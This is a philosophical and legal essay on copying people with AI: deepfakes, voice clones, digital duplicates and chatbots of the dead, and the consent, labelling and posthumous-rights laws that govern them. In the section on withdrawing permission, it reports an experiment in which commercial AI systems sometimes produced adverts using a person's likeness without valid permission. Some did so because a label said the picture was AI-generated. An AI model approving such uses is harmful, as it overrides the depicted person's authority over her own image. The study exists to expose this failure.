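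People kept trusting photographs, and Habgood-Coote credits this to a change in professional standards more than to any new technology. Around the end of the 19th century, American journalists began to treat "faker" as an insult, and news photographers later built their reputation on not being fakers. So he expects deepfakes to make recordings somewhat less reliable, as earlier fakes did, without changing the kind of evidence recordings provide.

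Habgood-Coote is right about the history, but the remedy he describes depends on people having a professional reputation to lose. A newspaper can dismiss a photographer who fakes a picture, but a stranger with a voice-cloning app may be anonymous. He was also reassured by how bad deepfakes were in 2022, which is less reassuring now, at least for voices, because listeners usually can't tell a clone from the person.

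Daniel Dennett was more alarmed than Rini. In his 2023 essay *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, he compared AI systems that pass as human to counterfeit money. A forged banknote may work for the person who spends it, but if enough of them circulate, nobody can rely on real ones. Dennett thought that counterfeit people could likewise destroy the trust that democracy depends on, and that our habit of treating anything that talks sensibly as a person makes us easy to exploit. He wanted severe penalties for making them and for passing them on. He also wanted manufacturers to build in watermarks and detectors, as photocopier makers do to prevent the copying of banknotes.

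Dennett had let researchers train a model on his own writing, and the model was not a counterfeit person in his sense as long as they disclosed that it was a model. His argument supports telling people what they are talking to, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with copying a particular person, since an invented persona can pass as human just as well.

### Did the person agree, and is the public deceived?

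Rothman thinks the legal treatment of a deepfake should depend on whether the person depicted authorised it and whether it deceives the public into thinking it is an authentic recording. She sorts deepfakes of people into four categories.

| Category | What defines it | Example | Who may have a complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised | The person didn't agree | "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song that imitated Drake and The Weeknd | The person, and the public if deceived |
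| Authorised | The person agreed to this use | The younger Eminem who dances with the real one in his video for "Houdini" | The public, if deceived |
| Deceptively authorised | Someone can claim legal permission, but the person didn't knowingly approve this use | Clones of two voice actors who say the company Lovo told them it wanted recordings only for research | The person, and the public if deceived |
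| Fictional | No real person is depicted | The AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood | The public, if deceived |

Most discussion has focused on unauthorised fakes, but Rothman would allow some of these for political commentary and stories about historical events, particularly when nobody mistakes them for real recordings. An authorised fake that deceives no one is presumptively harmless, even if it puts actors out of work. Fictional fakes are usually acceptable too, if audiences know what they are watching. New York now requires advertisers to disclose when they use a synthetic performer.

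The deceptively authorised category is the most original. A contract may let a company reuse someone's voice in ways she never imagined, or even let a stranger approve uses on her behalf. Audiences will presumably think she chose to say what they hear, so the use deceives them about authorisation even though the contract permits it.

Rothman's questions also expose a gap in Dogan and Lemley's proposal. Trademark law usually covers confusion about who sponsored something, not about whether a recording is real. So it wouldn't help fans who buy an authorised fake "live" recording, since they are right that the singer endorses it.

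But Rothman also thinks unauthorised fakes can injure people even if nobody is fooled. The Lovo case suggests she is right. Suppose Lovo had told every customer that the actors had agreed only to research use and objected to anything more. Nobody would have had a false belief about the voices, but the actors would still have had a complaint.

### What labels can do

Labels are the obvious remedy for deception, and the European Union's AI Act requires them. Under Article 50, companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can identify it as artificial. Those who use such a system to make a deepfake must clearly disclose that it is artificial by the time people first see or hear it. If the work is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, they can make the disclosure in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

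The duty to label deepfakes has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission had proposed extra time for some providers to add machine-readable marks, but not for users to add visible labels.

Article 50's disclosure duty doesn't cover people who use AI in a personal, non-professional capacity, so it probably wouldn't have applied to the patient who made the clip of Marta. The definition of a deepfake doesn't include text. A company that offers a chatbot must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, but it doesn't have to tell them that Ruth never agreed to it. In general, the Act addresses deception about authenticity and leaves authorisation to other laws. A label could easily cover both, for example by reading "AI-generated voice, not approved by the singer", and an advertiser who had to print that would probably hire the singer instead.

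It's also doubtful how well labels work on people who read them. In *Deepfaked online content is highly effective in manipulating people’s attitudes and intentions*, Hughes, Fried and colleagues showed that fakes can change what viewers think of someone. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky tested whether a warning prevents this. In three experiments, they showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Most participants who had first read a warning that the video was fake still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning. The researchers couldn't always rule out that something other than the confession had influenced these participants.

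If this is right, a viewer can know from a label that a confession is fake and still come away believing the person guilty. That false belief is more damaging than the one the label corrected. On the deception account, some labelled fakes can therefore still be wrong, because the wrong depends on what people end up believing, not on whether the maker attached a notice.

Labels also get lost, as when Elon Musk reposted the parody of Kamala Harris without its label. Flattery and Miller think the risk of this can make the original maker dishonest. On their view, a label probably makes a deepfake honest if the maker adds it to prevent deception and believes it will work. A small watermark fails this test if the maker expects others to crop it out and show the video to the same broad audience.

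That seems too strict when the maker has done everything reasonable. A novelist can foresee that some readers will take her narrator's opinions for her own, but she doesn't intend them to. Likewise, if someone removes a prominent label from a video, that person, not the maker, deceives the people who see it afterwards. The maker is more to blame if he chose a tiny watermark when he could have put the notice in the middle of the joke.

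None of this fully accounts for Marta's case. Even if the label on her clip works perfectly, so that no viewer believes anything false about her or thinks less of her, the patient has still degraded her. A deception theorist could insist that he hasn't wronged her, but this is very hard to believe. It's better to concede that copying someone can wrong them by degrading them as well as by deception. The theorist's position is more plausible in the Private Companion case, where it's less clear that the user has wronged Ruth at all.

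### The Emergency Call

The deception account is strongest in the Emergency Call, where a fraudster uses a voice clone to convince a parent that their daughter is speaking and is in danger. A stranger could have made the same claim by text message, but the parent would have wanted proof, which the voice seems to provide.

If the parent pays, the fraudster can't defend himself by saying they paid willingly, since they agreed only because they believed his lie. Even a parent who becomes suspicious and pays nothing has a serious complaint, because he has put them through several minutes of terror.

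The fraudster exploits and damages the parent's trust in the daughter, though she loses no money and nobody thinks worse of her. The parent responds at once because her voice has always meant that she was there. The next time she calls in real trouble, the parent may hesitate or hang up. The fraudster has done to her credibility what the boy who cried wolf did to his own. Even if the parent had seen through the call immediately and trusted her as much as ever, the fraudster would still have tried to use trust that belonged to her.

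The two complaints can be separated by changing the case. Suppose the daughter is in on the fraud and supplied the recordings for half the money. She has authorised the clone, so it no longer wrongs her, but the parent has at least as strong a complaint as before, and now has one against her too. Suppose instead that a bank plays the clone at a fraud-awareness class, after telling the parent exactly what it is. The parent has no complaint. If the bank never asked the daughter, she might object, but only by appealing to her authority over her voice, because nobody has deceived anyone.

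A good motive wouldn't entirely remove the wrong. If the daughter were unconscious in a foreign hospital, a friend might clone her voice to ask her parent for money, because the parent wouldn't send it to a stranger. The parent might be grateful afterwards, and the friend might have done the right thing. But the friend would still owe the parent an explanation, and probably an apology for making them think they had spoken to their daughter.

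Other people can contribute to the deception without being dishonest. If the parent forwards the fraudster's voicemail to an uncle and asks him to help, the parent innocently misleads the uncle, as Hank misled his followers. The company that supplied the cloning software may also have told no lies, but if it let a stranger clone the daughter's voice from a holiday video without checking that she agreed, it was careless about an obvious danger to her and her parent.

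Labels would do little to stop this crime. A spoken notice would ruin the fraud, so the fraudster would remove it, and a machine-readable mark wouldn't help a frightened parent on the phone. The parent would do better to hang up and call the daughter's number. That will usually expose the fraud, but it means her voice is no longer enough to convince her parent that she is calling.

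## What consent and licences can permit

If the singer in the Advert had agreed to let her voice be used to sell the crisps, she would have no complaint. Permission can turn an act that would wrong someone into one that doesn't. But it has to come from the right person and cover what the other party does. The second requirement is harder to meet with a clone than with a recording, because a clone can be made to say things that nobody had thought of when the singer signed.

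### Agreeing to one use and getting another

The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage allege that the AI startup Lovo used their voices without authorisation in a text-to-speech product, as Paubox's *What is the NO FAKES Act?* reports. They had sold the recordings through the freelance marketplace Fiverr. Lehrman earned $1,200 and says the client told him the recordings were for academic research. Sage earned $400 and says hers were for test scripts for radio adverts. They later heard a chatbot give an interview in Lehrman's voice on a podcast about AI and Hollywood. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, but let them continue suing for breach of contract and under the state's privacy and consumer protection statutes.

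If the allegations are true, the actors' consent was defective in two ways. Lovo would have obtained it by deception, and permission for research would not have covered selling voice clones even if it had been obtained honestly.

Performers who sign very broad contracts are in a weaker position, because they agreed to something like what happened. Preminger and Kugler found sample clauses that let a company use someone's likeness "throughout the universe in perpetuity". One of Yale's forms for visiting speakers lets the university edit and use recordings of them for ever, even in media not yet invented, and releases it from defamation claims. American courts have generally enforced broad terms. One football player lost a case over his appearance in a video game because he had signed a standard contract giving away the right to license his likeness.

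These clauses were less harmful when a company could only re-edit existing footage. Preminger and Kugler want courts to assume that a contract doesn't permit a digital replica unless it mentions one, and that permission covers a single use unless the contract describes others. They compare this to the separate agreements that actors sign before nude scenes. The 2023 Screen Actors Guild contract has a similar rule for reusing a replica in a new film. Bruce Willis negotiated his own limit when he licensed a digital twin for one Russian telecoms advert.

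Requiring a company to describe every sentence a replica will say would be impractical. An actor can validly agree to a year of supermarket adverts without seeing the scripts, because she knows what supermarket adverts are like. If her contract says only "advertising", the company may use her replica to advertise rifles, and her signature is poor evidence that she agreed to that.

Hutiri and colleagues argue that an artist who lets a developer train on her work makes a single yes-or-no choice, and then has no direct control over how, where or for how long people use the model. They would rather let artists set conditions that apply each time a user asks the model for something. Even then, the singers, songwriter and producer of one song could each want different conditions.

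### Selling an identity for good

On the property account, it's hard to see why a singer shouldn't sell her voice outright. People sell houses permanently, and a buyer who can keep the voice will pay more for it.

The autonomy account counts against letting a singer sell all future control of her voice. Suppose she does so at 22, becomes a vegetarian at 40, and then hears her voice in a sausage advertisement. She chose to sell, but the sale took away the control that the account is meant to protect. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people's freedom doesn't entitle them to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justified letting them choose.

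Rothman developed the legal version of this argument in *The Inalienable Right of Publicity* (2012). A person's identity can't be separated from them, so whoever owns the right of publicity gains power over what that person does in public. If the right can be transferred, creditors may also try to take it. O. J. Simpson had been found liable for killing Fred Goldman's son. In 2006 Goldman asked a California court for Simpson's publicity rights to help pay the judgment, but the judge refused. "No one should own another person," Rothman said, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?*. She objected to two early bills in Congress on digital replicas because they would let a company control someone's voice and likeness for ever.

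The autonomy account can allow permanent permission for finished recordings while ruling out a permanent transfer of the power to make new ones. An actor can't withdraw a film because she regrets a scene she shot at 22, but she chose to give that performance, whereas the buyer of her voice can produce performances she never chose. This rule would lower the price performers get, and a poor performer may need the money from an outright sale more than she needs control. But it would also prevent studios from making a permanent transfer a condition of getting work, which matters most to performers with the least bargaining power.

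The dignity account raises a different question, whether some uses are wrong even if the person agreed to them. In 1995 France's highest administrative court let a town ban dwarf-throwing, although Manuel Wackenheim, whom customers threw, wanted to keep his job. It is uncomfortable to protect a man's dignity by overruling him. If a comedian licenses a replica of herself for humiliating sketches, her consent probably means they don't wrong her, at least while she can still stop them.

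On the deception account, neither a sale nor a licence is enough, because the singer can't consent on behalf of her fans.

### The NO FAKES Act

Congress has since considered several versions of the NO FAKES Act, which would create a federal right over digital replicas. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the latest version on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

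The committee text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) classifies the right as property but doesn't let living people transfer it, even through bankruptcy. They can only license it, for at most ten years at a time. An adult must sign the licence personally, and it must include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. A child's licence can last at most five years, needs a court's approval, and ends when the child turns 18. Collective bargaining agreements that deal with digital replicas can set other terms.

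The bill applies to realistic copies of a voice or appearance that someone makes available to the public, so it wouldn't cover Ruth's chatbot. Disclosing the use of AI in a label is not a defence under the bill, which fits the autonomy account better than the deception account.

Record companies and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA support the NO FAKES Act. They argue for licensing partly because a replica can replace the performer's work. *The NO FAKES Act is urgent, carefully crafted and constitutionally sound*, an opinion piece in the Daily Journal, argues that free speech doesn't include a right to use someone's biometric identity to create a market substitute for their labour. Licences also let performers take jobs they couldn't do in person. *The Next Music Asset*, by the law firm Paul Hastings, says that state laws vary so much that artists, distributors and investors can't be sure what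 they are buying or selling, and that a uniform federal right would help to fix this.

Rothman supports regulating replicas, but thinks the No FAKES Act could make matters worse by legitimising deceptive ones. In *Revised No FAKES Act Still Poses Danger of Our Losing Control*, Rothman (2025) criticised the previous year's version for letting "authorized representatives" sign licences without the person's knowledge. The new text fixes this for living adults, but still counts a company as a right holder if a licence lets it authorise uses. A singer could therefore sign once and leave later approvals to her label.

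Her other main criticisms still apply. She worries that courts will accept "in audio-visual works" as a reasonably specific description, which would allow pornography that the person never had in mind. She also points out that a company can go on using replicas it made under a licence after the licence expires. That is reasonable for a finished audiobook, as it is for an old film, but a drinks company with a broad licence could generate thousands of adverts in the licence's last month and release them over the next thirty years. Limiting new releases as well as new recordings would close this gap. The bill also does not require labels on authorised replicas, so it does little for audiences who think a licensed performance is real.

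### Withdrawing permission

In *Illusions of Control*, Binker Cosen (2026) studies services that let ordinary people copy themselves. She built a digital replica of herself within days, on a small budget, and had it step in for her during a talk about deepfakes. Such a replica can go on speaking or answering messages even when the person it copies takes no part, on topics that person never discussed, so a single act of consent has to cover an open-ended series of performances.

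Companies that make replicas often check consent carefully at the start, for example by having users read a consent statement aloud. They may also ask for permission to train other models on the recordings. A user who later wants to keep the replica but withdraw from training may have to accept both or give up both. Deleting the replica usually deletes the model attached to the user's account, but other models trained on the recordings may stay as they are. The user can't inspect those models and would struggle to prove in court that the company had kept anything.

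Withdrawing consent therefore has a limited effect. The company can stop generating new performances, which matters most on the autonomy account, but it can't make people forget the old ones. It would also be unfair to make a film-maker destroy a finished film because an actor changed her mind. But people can't foresee what a general-purpose duplicate will say, so they should be able to shut it down at any time, even if they have to return some of the fee.

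Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, proposes five controls for a licensed likeness:

- Scope: someone checks each use against the purpose, channel and period that the person agreed to.
- Provenance: a record shows where an image came from and how people have altered it.
- Attribution: audiences learn that AI was involved and who holds the rights.
- Settlement: a record of each use matches the payment for it.
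- Revocation: the person can narrow or withdraw permission, and later requests fail.

Ren tested how five commercial AI systems handle the scope, provenance and revocation of consent, using Ren's own face as the only subject. In 1,014 runs, the systems received a picture and a request to use it, usually with a record of whether Ren had agreed. When the prompt said that any use needed valid permission, the systems approved none of the 540 requests that lacked it in the main experiment, including those where Ren had withdrawn permission or granted it for something else. When the prompt gave no rule, they wrote the requested advertising material in 12 of 75 unauthorised cases, but never when Ren had refused or withdrawn permission.

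In a separate test, the systems were given an AI-generated portrait of Ren with a note saying that AI had made it, and no record of permission. They wrongly approved the advert in 5 of 15 runs, and in 8 of 15 when the note also named the company requesting the advert as the copyright holder. Their stated reasoning was that an AI-generated picture doesn't show a real person, so nobody's permission was necessary. The label, which was meant to stop people mistaking AI-generated pictures for real ones, led the systems to overlook Ren's authority to permit or refuse the use.

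The experiment used one face and a handful of pictures, so it can show that this mistake happens but not how often. Ren also declares involvement in a commercial project with Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud business, on authorised AI use of artists' likenesses. A company in that business would benefit if people decided that likenesses need detailed licensing records, so it would be good for someone else to repeat the experiment.

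### When is a duplicate permissible?

In *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024), Danaher and Nyholm propose that creating and using a digital duplicate is permissible if five conditions hold, only one of which is consent. They call this principle "minimally viable" because they want conditions that people with different moral views could accept.

The first condition is informed consent to creating the duplicate and to continuing to use it. A lecturer who lets her university build a duplicate of her for a single course hasn't agreed to its teaching for the next decade. The second is that the duplicate does at least some good, which is easy to satisfy, since answering students' questions at midnight would be enough. The third is transparency with the people who deal with the duplicate. The students have to know that they aren't writing to the lecturer, even if she doesn't mind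 them thinking that they are.

The fourth condition is that someone takes appropriate steps to reduce harms and risks, for example by stopping the duplicate from giving medical advice. The fifth is that the situation doesn't call for the real person's presence. If a lecturer sends her duplicate to comfort a bereaved student who knows it is a duplicate, she has met the other conditions but has still let the student down.

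This combination seems better than any single account of the wrong, because the first condition protects the person copied and the third protects the audience. But the word "appropriate" leaves much undecided. The principle also offers little direct guidance on people who neither agreed to the duplicate nor talk to it, but whose words were used to make it.

### Other people's messages

Most of a person's correspondence comes from other people. In the Personal Imitation Game, the man the system imitated could give permission for the use of his own messages, but the archive also held about 265,000 messages from other people.

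These people can have two complaints. The first is that the archive can expose what they said in confidence. If a friend once wrote to him about her miscarriage, a retrieval system might use her message to answer a stranger's question. Removing her messages doesn't entirely solve this, because his reply, "I'm so sorry about the baby", also reveals what happened. The second complaint is that the archive contains enough of her jokes and opinions for someone to build a duplicate of her as well.

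If someone builds an AI duplicate of himself from his correspondence, requiring permission from everyone who ever wrote to him would be too strict. That rule would let any old friend veto the duplicate, and people may write memoirs without asking everyone they have known. But a duplicate may disclose a secret whenever someone asks the right question, whereas a memoirist decides which secrets to leave out. One compromise follows the old law on letters, which let recipients keep letters but not publish them. If only he can use the duplicate, his friends have little to object to. If he opens it to customers or fans, he should build it from his own side of the correspondence, remove what others told him in confidence, and ask anyone whose private life he wants it to discuss.

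### The Restored Voice

The man in the Restored Voice wants a clone of his own voice because illness has taken his speech. The actor Val Kilmer got one after throat cancer, and Preminger and Kugler describe how it let him take speaking roles again. On any of the four accounts, the man's clone is about as clear a case of permissible copying as there could be. He isn't taking anyone else's identity, the clone says what he wants to say, and his friends know why he uses it.

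The usual safeguards can still fail him. A company that accepts only spoken consent will turn him away for the same reason he needs the clone. He needs another way to prove who he is and agree, such as typing during a video call.

It also doesn't make sense to ask him for a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, since he intends to use his voice for whatever he wants to say. Binker Cosen notes that Synthesia, which makes talking avatars, restricts what they may say about matters such as religious practices, depending partly on the customer's subscription. A company may have good reasons to limit a corporate presenter, but a man should be able to argue about religion at dinner whatever his subscription. The company that provides his voice can still refuse to help him defraud someone, but it should interfere about as little as a telephone company does.

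A man who has lost his voice and speaks through a clone needs it for life, while the company that provides it may want to change its prices or close. Users usually can't move a trained replica to another service, so he could lose his voice a second time. Being able to keep using the clone matters more to him than being able to withdraw consent. He should be able to refuse training on his recordings without giving up the clone, and he should keep the original files so that another company can rebuild it.

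Suppose he used to narrate audiobooks and had sold his voice outright to a publisher. The publisher could charge him for giving a public talk in it, or forbid the talk because it competes with the books. Under the NO FAKES Act he couldn't have sold it outright, but an exclusive ten-year licence might put him in much the same position while it lasted. He probably should have negotiated an exception, as a property theorist can say, but few healthy narrators expect to need permission to talk, and a fair law would not let a publisher buy the power to refuse it.

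His illness may also progress. As long as he types each sentence, the clone speaks only the words he chose. If typing becomes exhausting, he might add a model that has read his old messages and suggests replies. A suggestion that he reads and selects is still his. If the model starts answering before he has chosen, his family will hear his voice saying things he may not mean, and he may be too tired to correct the mistakes. He might accept this for ordering lunch but not for decisions about his treatment. He should settle those limits while he can still explain them, and keep a simple way to stop the voice, such as a switch he can press with one finger.

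## Reproducing the dead

When the man in the Restored Voice dies, the clone of his voice will still work. He won't be able to press the switch, earn a fee or agree to anything, and nothing anyone makes the clone say will embarrass him. If his grandson rents it out to advertise stairlifts, many people will feel this wrongs the man, but it's hard to see how anyone can wrong a man who no longer exists.

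### Can anyone wrong the dead?

Epicurus argued around 300 BC that death is nothing to us, because we don't exist once it has come. He wanted to cure people of the fear of dying, but his argument also applies to whatever happens after death. A wrong needs a victim, and a dead person no longer exists when an AI system reproduces their voice for a stairlift advert.

The philosophers Joel Feinberg and George Pitcher replied in 1984 that the victim is the person who used to be alive. Feinberg held that harming people means setting back their interests, and that many of our interests concern the world rather than our experience of it. A mother, for example, wants her children to do well, not just to believe that they are doing well. Events after her death can therefore defeat this interest, just as events she never hears about can. Pitcher distinguished the dead person, "mouldering, perhaps, in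 a grave", from the same person at some stage of life, and thought that wronging the dead means wronging them as they were when alive.

Harming the dead seems to require backwards causation, since an advert in 2040 would have to harm a man who died in 2030. Pitcher answered that later events can make earlier facts true without causing anything. If the world ends during the next presidency, the current president is already the second-to-last, although nothing has happened to him. The advert likewise makes it true that the man's wish to stay out of advertising was always going to fail. A sceptic can accept this and still deny that the man suffered any misfortune. The sceptic may add that we carry out wills because living people want to know that others will carry out theirs.

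Suppose a man promises a dying friend to burn her diaries unread. He means it, but after the funeral he reads them, then burns them and tells nobody. Most people would say he betrayed her, and they wouldn't be thinking of how promise-keeping benefits the public. Anyone who accepts that an undiscovered trespasser wrongs a homeowner already believes that a wrong needn't affect its victim's experience. Epicurus can still object that the homeowner exists and the friend doesn't. Pitcher replies that she existed when the man made her the promise.

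### The four accounts after death

Death makes the least difference to the deception account, because the audience is still alive. The makers of a documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain used a synthetic copy of his voice for lines he had never said, and didn't tell viewers. *A Right to Be Left Dead* (Bartholomew 2024) shows a similar pattern in American law. Claims for injured dignity mostly end at death, but a celebrity's estate can still sue if customers are likely to think the estate approved a product.

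On the property account, a voice passes to the heirs, so someone can always complain about its use. But an heir who complains about lost fees is complaining on his own behalf. The case for ownership is also weaker after death, because the dead can't do more work. In *Postmortem Privacy*, Allen and Rothman (2024) doubt that the prospect of income after death motivates many people while they are alive. An owner can even use the property against the person it came from. Bettie Page, famous in the 1950s for pin-up and bondage pictures, gave up that work for religion and later tried to suppress her old films. Since her death, an unrelated company has owned her name, likeness and voice, and has marketed her in connection with sex toys.

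The dignity account doesn't depend on the victim's feelings, as Marta's case showed, so it can cover the dead. Indicator's *Digital desecrations* describes deepfakes that mock people for the way they died. If similar mockery would wrong a living person who laughed it off, it's odd to think it wouldn't wrong someone who has died. In a 1971 case about a novel whose villain resembled a dead actor, Germany's Constitutional Court held that the state's duty to protect human dignity doesn't end at death.

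Autonomy is harder to apply. The comedian Robin Williams barred the use of his name, voice and likeness for 25 years after his death, and Axios' *Deepfaked after death* (2025) reports that some people now add clauses to their wills against digital copies. Ignoring such instructions overrides the person's decision. But most people leave no instructions, and many died before they could have imagined the technology. No one can ask them, which is why Allen and Rothman hesitate to say that posthumous rights serve the autonomy of the dead.

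### The living people with a stake

Allen and Rothman conclude that the law should protect the dead mainly for the sake of three groups of living people. Everyone who will die, whom they call "future-decedents", has an interest in peace of mind. People may also write less candidly if they expect companies to turn their messages into chatbots. Those who were close to the dead person, the "relational-living", have an interest in grieving undisturbed and keeping their own secrets. Society has an interest in treating the dead with respect, but also in being free to discuss and depict them.

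This approach needs no backwards causation, because the worry occurs while the person is alive. However, it explains the need for a rule better than it explains whom a particular breach wrongs. Suppose someone makes a cruel chatbot of a man who died in 1995, never having worried about chatbots, and who has no surviving friends or relatives. On this approach, the people with a complaint are strangers whose confidence the chatbot might weaken. That seems wrong, at least to anyone who thinks that the friend with the diaries had a complaint of her own.

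The time since death matters to all three groups. Story and Jenkins think that whether distributing deepfake pornography of a dead person is wrong in itself depends on how long ago the person died. This is plausible if the wrong is tampering with a social identity, because that identity fades as those who remember the person die. A fake of a woman who died last month changes how her colleagues think of her, but nobody alive knew Julius Caesar. A California judge made a similar point in 1979 by asking whether George Washington's descendants could sue over the dollar bill.

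Bartholomew proposes a right against digital reanimation that lasts 20 years, or about one generation. A shorter term might set off a rush to exploit stars as soon as they died, and a longer one would let estates keep reusing old performers in place of new ones. People could also choose to have the right end at their death, leaving anyone free to reproduce them. These are sensible reasons to limit an heir's monopoly, but they are an odd basis for a right to be left dead, since anyone could reproduce the person after 20 years. He would also restrict the right to people who had exploited their identities commercially. Allen and Rothman reject that kind of restriction because it protects only those who already have lawyers.

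### New York's amendment and the Presley suit

In 2020, New York created a right over digital replicas of dead performers, but limited liability to replicas likely to deceive the public. According to Rothman, an amendment signed on 11 December 2025 removed that limit, so a producer can now be liable without deceiving anyone. The law therefore fits the property and autonomy accounts better, although the legislature wrote the original provision for people who acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living, which excludes most people.

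The owners of Elvis Presley's rights base their claim even more plainly on property. In November 2026 they sued the music generator Suno in a federal court in California, under copyright law and Tennessee's ELVIS Act. Henderson reports that they submitted nearly 50 recordings as examples and want Suno to destroy unauthorised copies, including those in its datasets. Suno says it doesn't allow prompts for specific artists' names and screens uploads for misuse. The owners' representative called Presley's name, image, likeness and music some of the world's most valuable intellectual property.

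Presley died in 1977, so under Bartholomew's proposal the right would have expired in 1997. In 1980 a federal appeals court refused to let anyone own his identity after his death, calling the names and pictures of famous people "a common asset to be shared". Tennessee law has since allowed it. Fans who mistake a generated song for a lost recording would have a complaint whoever owned the rights. But it's doubtful that an openly artificial song wrongs Presley half a century after his death, and the suit can succeed without anyone showing that it does.

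### The Zhang Xuefeng personas

Zhang Xuefeng advised Chinese families on which universities and subjects to choose after the national entrance examination. He died on 24 March 2026. Within weeks, independent developers had used his books, interviews and speeches to write "skills", reusable instructions that make a general-purpose AI system answer as he might. According to one post about an AI version, he had died sixteen days earlier.

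In *His Name, Their Judgment*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) studied how users of the social platform Xiaohongshu reacted to the personas. They ran six searches, took the first 100 results from each, and found 115 posts directly about the personas. They read these along with about 900 comments and grouped the arguments into themes. This method shows what people argued about, but not how many held each view. Users of other platforms may have reacted differently.

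Some people found the personas useful. A student's older sibling combined one with nearly 600 scanned pages of admissions records, and the family discovered courses it hadn't considered. But the extracted data contained errors, and the family had to judge for itself which courses suited the student. An advertiser promised parents an at-home consultation with Zhang, then added that he was selling only the installation.

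Commenters also pointed out that the advice would go out of date, and one said this would happen within "one or two years". A developer suggested collecting other people's experiences, rewriting them in Zhang's style and training the model on them. The persona would then be more useful, but its new advice would be other people's opinions under Zhang's name. Zhang can't change his mind and explain why, as a living adviser could, so the persona must either go out of date or give opinions he never held.

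The users disagreed most about permission. Some thought that a free tool fit Zhang's own commitments, and one said that opposing it meant opposing families with fewer resources. Others asked whether his relatives had agreed, or objected that Zhang, who had helped others choose, couldn't choose whether to become an AI. Helping poor families is a good reason to spread Zhang's methods but a weaker reason to use his name, because a developer could offer the same advice under another name. Fewer families might trust it, but they would judge the advice instead of relying on a reputation that Zhang can no longer defend.

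### Comfort and harm to the bereaved

The most common defence of memorial chatbots is that they help people grieve. In a well-known case, Joshua Barbeau used a service called Project December to simulate his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, eight years after her death, and the conversations gave him comfort and a sense of farewell. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) reports that other early users found such conversations cathartic. Critics fear that users will become dependent on the chatbot or find it harder to accept the death, and that young children may not understand that a simulated parent is dead.

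Neither side has much evidence. The favourable accounts come from people who chose to try a chatbot, and nobody knows how they would have felt without one. Defenders also cite an estimate that nearly 96% of people keep up some bond with the dead, for instance through dreams or by talking at a grave. It is therefore unreasonable to treat every continuing bond as a disorder, but a chatbot, unlike a grave, replies. The philosopher Nora Freya Lindemann argues that developers should have to show that these chatbots are safe and effective before people use them widely, as with an experimental treatment.

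That seems right for companies that promise healing, but too strict for a daughter who builds something at home. In *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined the public pages of 93 services, including pet memorials and general tools for copying people. By their count, 63 used the language of comfort, healing or treatment, and 40 of those didn't direct users to any crisis resource.

### Heirs and companies

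A driver killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage incident, and in 2025 Pelkey's family showed an Arizona court a video in which an AI avatar of him spoke forgivingly to the driver. His relatives wanted him to speak for himself, and the judge said he loved the video. But the words weren't Pelkey's. If his relatives believed he would have forgiven the driver, they could have said so, and the court could have weighed that as their opinion of him, but the avatar made their testimony sound like his.

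Relatives can speak for the dead, much as they can tell a doctor what an unconscious patient would want, but they must be willing to report wishes they don't share. In the 1890s a man who was both nephew and stepson to Mary Hamilton Schuyler tried to stop a women's group from putting up a statue of her beside one of the suffrage campaigner Susan B. Anthony. He said she had been a retiring woman with no sympathy for such movements. People who had known her disagreed, and he knew little about her public work, which included founding a school of design for women. Allen and Rothman use the case to argue that heirs without written instructions should need clear and convincing evidence of what the person wanted. They would also let people appoint a friend to decide.

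Relatives also have their own complaints. When a stranger made a video of the dead singer Qiao Renliang greeting his fans, his father asked for its removal and said that nobody had consulted the family. He could object to coming across his son in an advert or a feed without proving what his son would have wanted.

A company that hosts a memorial chatbot has power over both the dead person and the family. Zohny (2025), in *The Specter of Corporate Necromancy*, warns that the company could use a dead man's voice to advertise to his own children, or alter his opinions when it updates the model. Since the copy could last for centuries, he suggests that the harm to the dead person might have no limit. This suggestion is hard to accept because it implies that enough adverts could make any life, however happy, a bad one to have lived. On Pitcher's view, the man had a limited number of interests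 when he died, and a company can't keep defeating the same ones for ever.

The European Union's main data protection law doesn't cover the dead, though member states can protect them. Most American states have adopted a model law that makes platforms follow the instructions users leave through the platforms' online tools, but it lets the platforms decide which options to offer. Bartholomew wants every platform to offer complete deletion. Of the 53 services for commemorating dead people in Shi and DiFranzo's audit, 49 gave little clear public information about how to object to a copy, and 45 gave little about how to delete or export one. Some may have better procedures that aren't public, but a relative without an account can't see them. A company that holds a dead person's messages to make a copy of that person should use them for nothing else, and an heir's signature shouldn't be enough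 to let it sell the dead person's endorsement.

### The Father's Voice

A daughter asks for a chatbot of her dead father. She has his letters and voicemails, and as far as she knows, he never said whether he would want one. She isn't deceived, selling anything or trying to degrade him. Inheritance is a poor guide to whether she may talk to the chatbot, though a strict property theorist might say that her brother owns half the voice if he inherited half the estate.

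The remaining issue is her father's authority over what speaks in his name. The user of the Private Companion could have asked Ruth, but the daughter can't ask her father. She should do what an honest executor would and look for evidence of what he would have thought, including evidence she would rather not find. If he burned his own letters and hated hearing himself on tape, she shouldn't take his silence about chatbots as encouragement. If he recorded stories for his grandchildren, she can be more confident that he would have approved. When the evidence is balanced, missing him seems reason enough to go ahead. He has no friendships left for the chatbot to disturb, and if Epicurus is right that death puts us beyond harm, he has no claim at all.

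The chatbot could still change how she remembers him. If she asks whether he forgave her for missing his last birthday, it will probably say yes, because that is what loving fathers tend to say. After a few years she may not be sure which kind remarks came from him and which came from the chatbot. If Feinberg is right, this matters to her father too, since he presumably wanted her to remember him rather than an average of other fathers.

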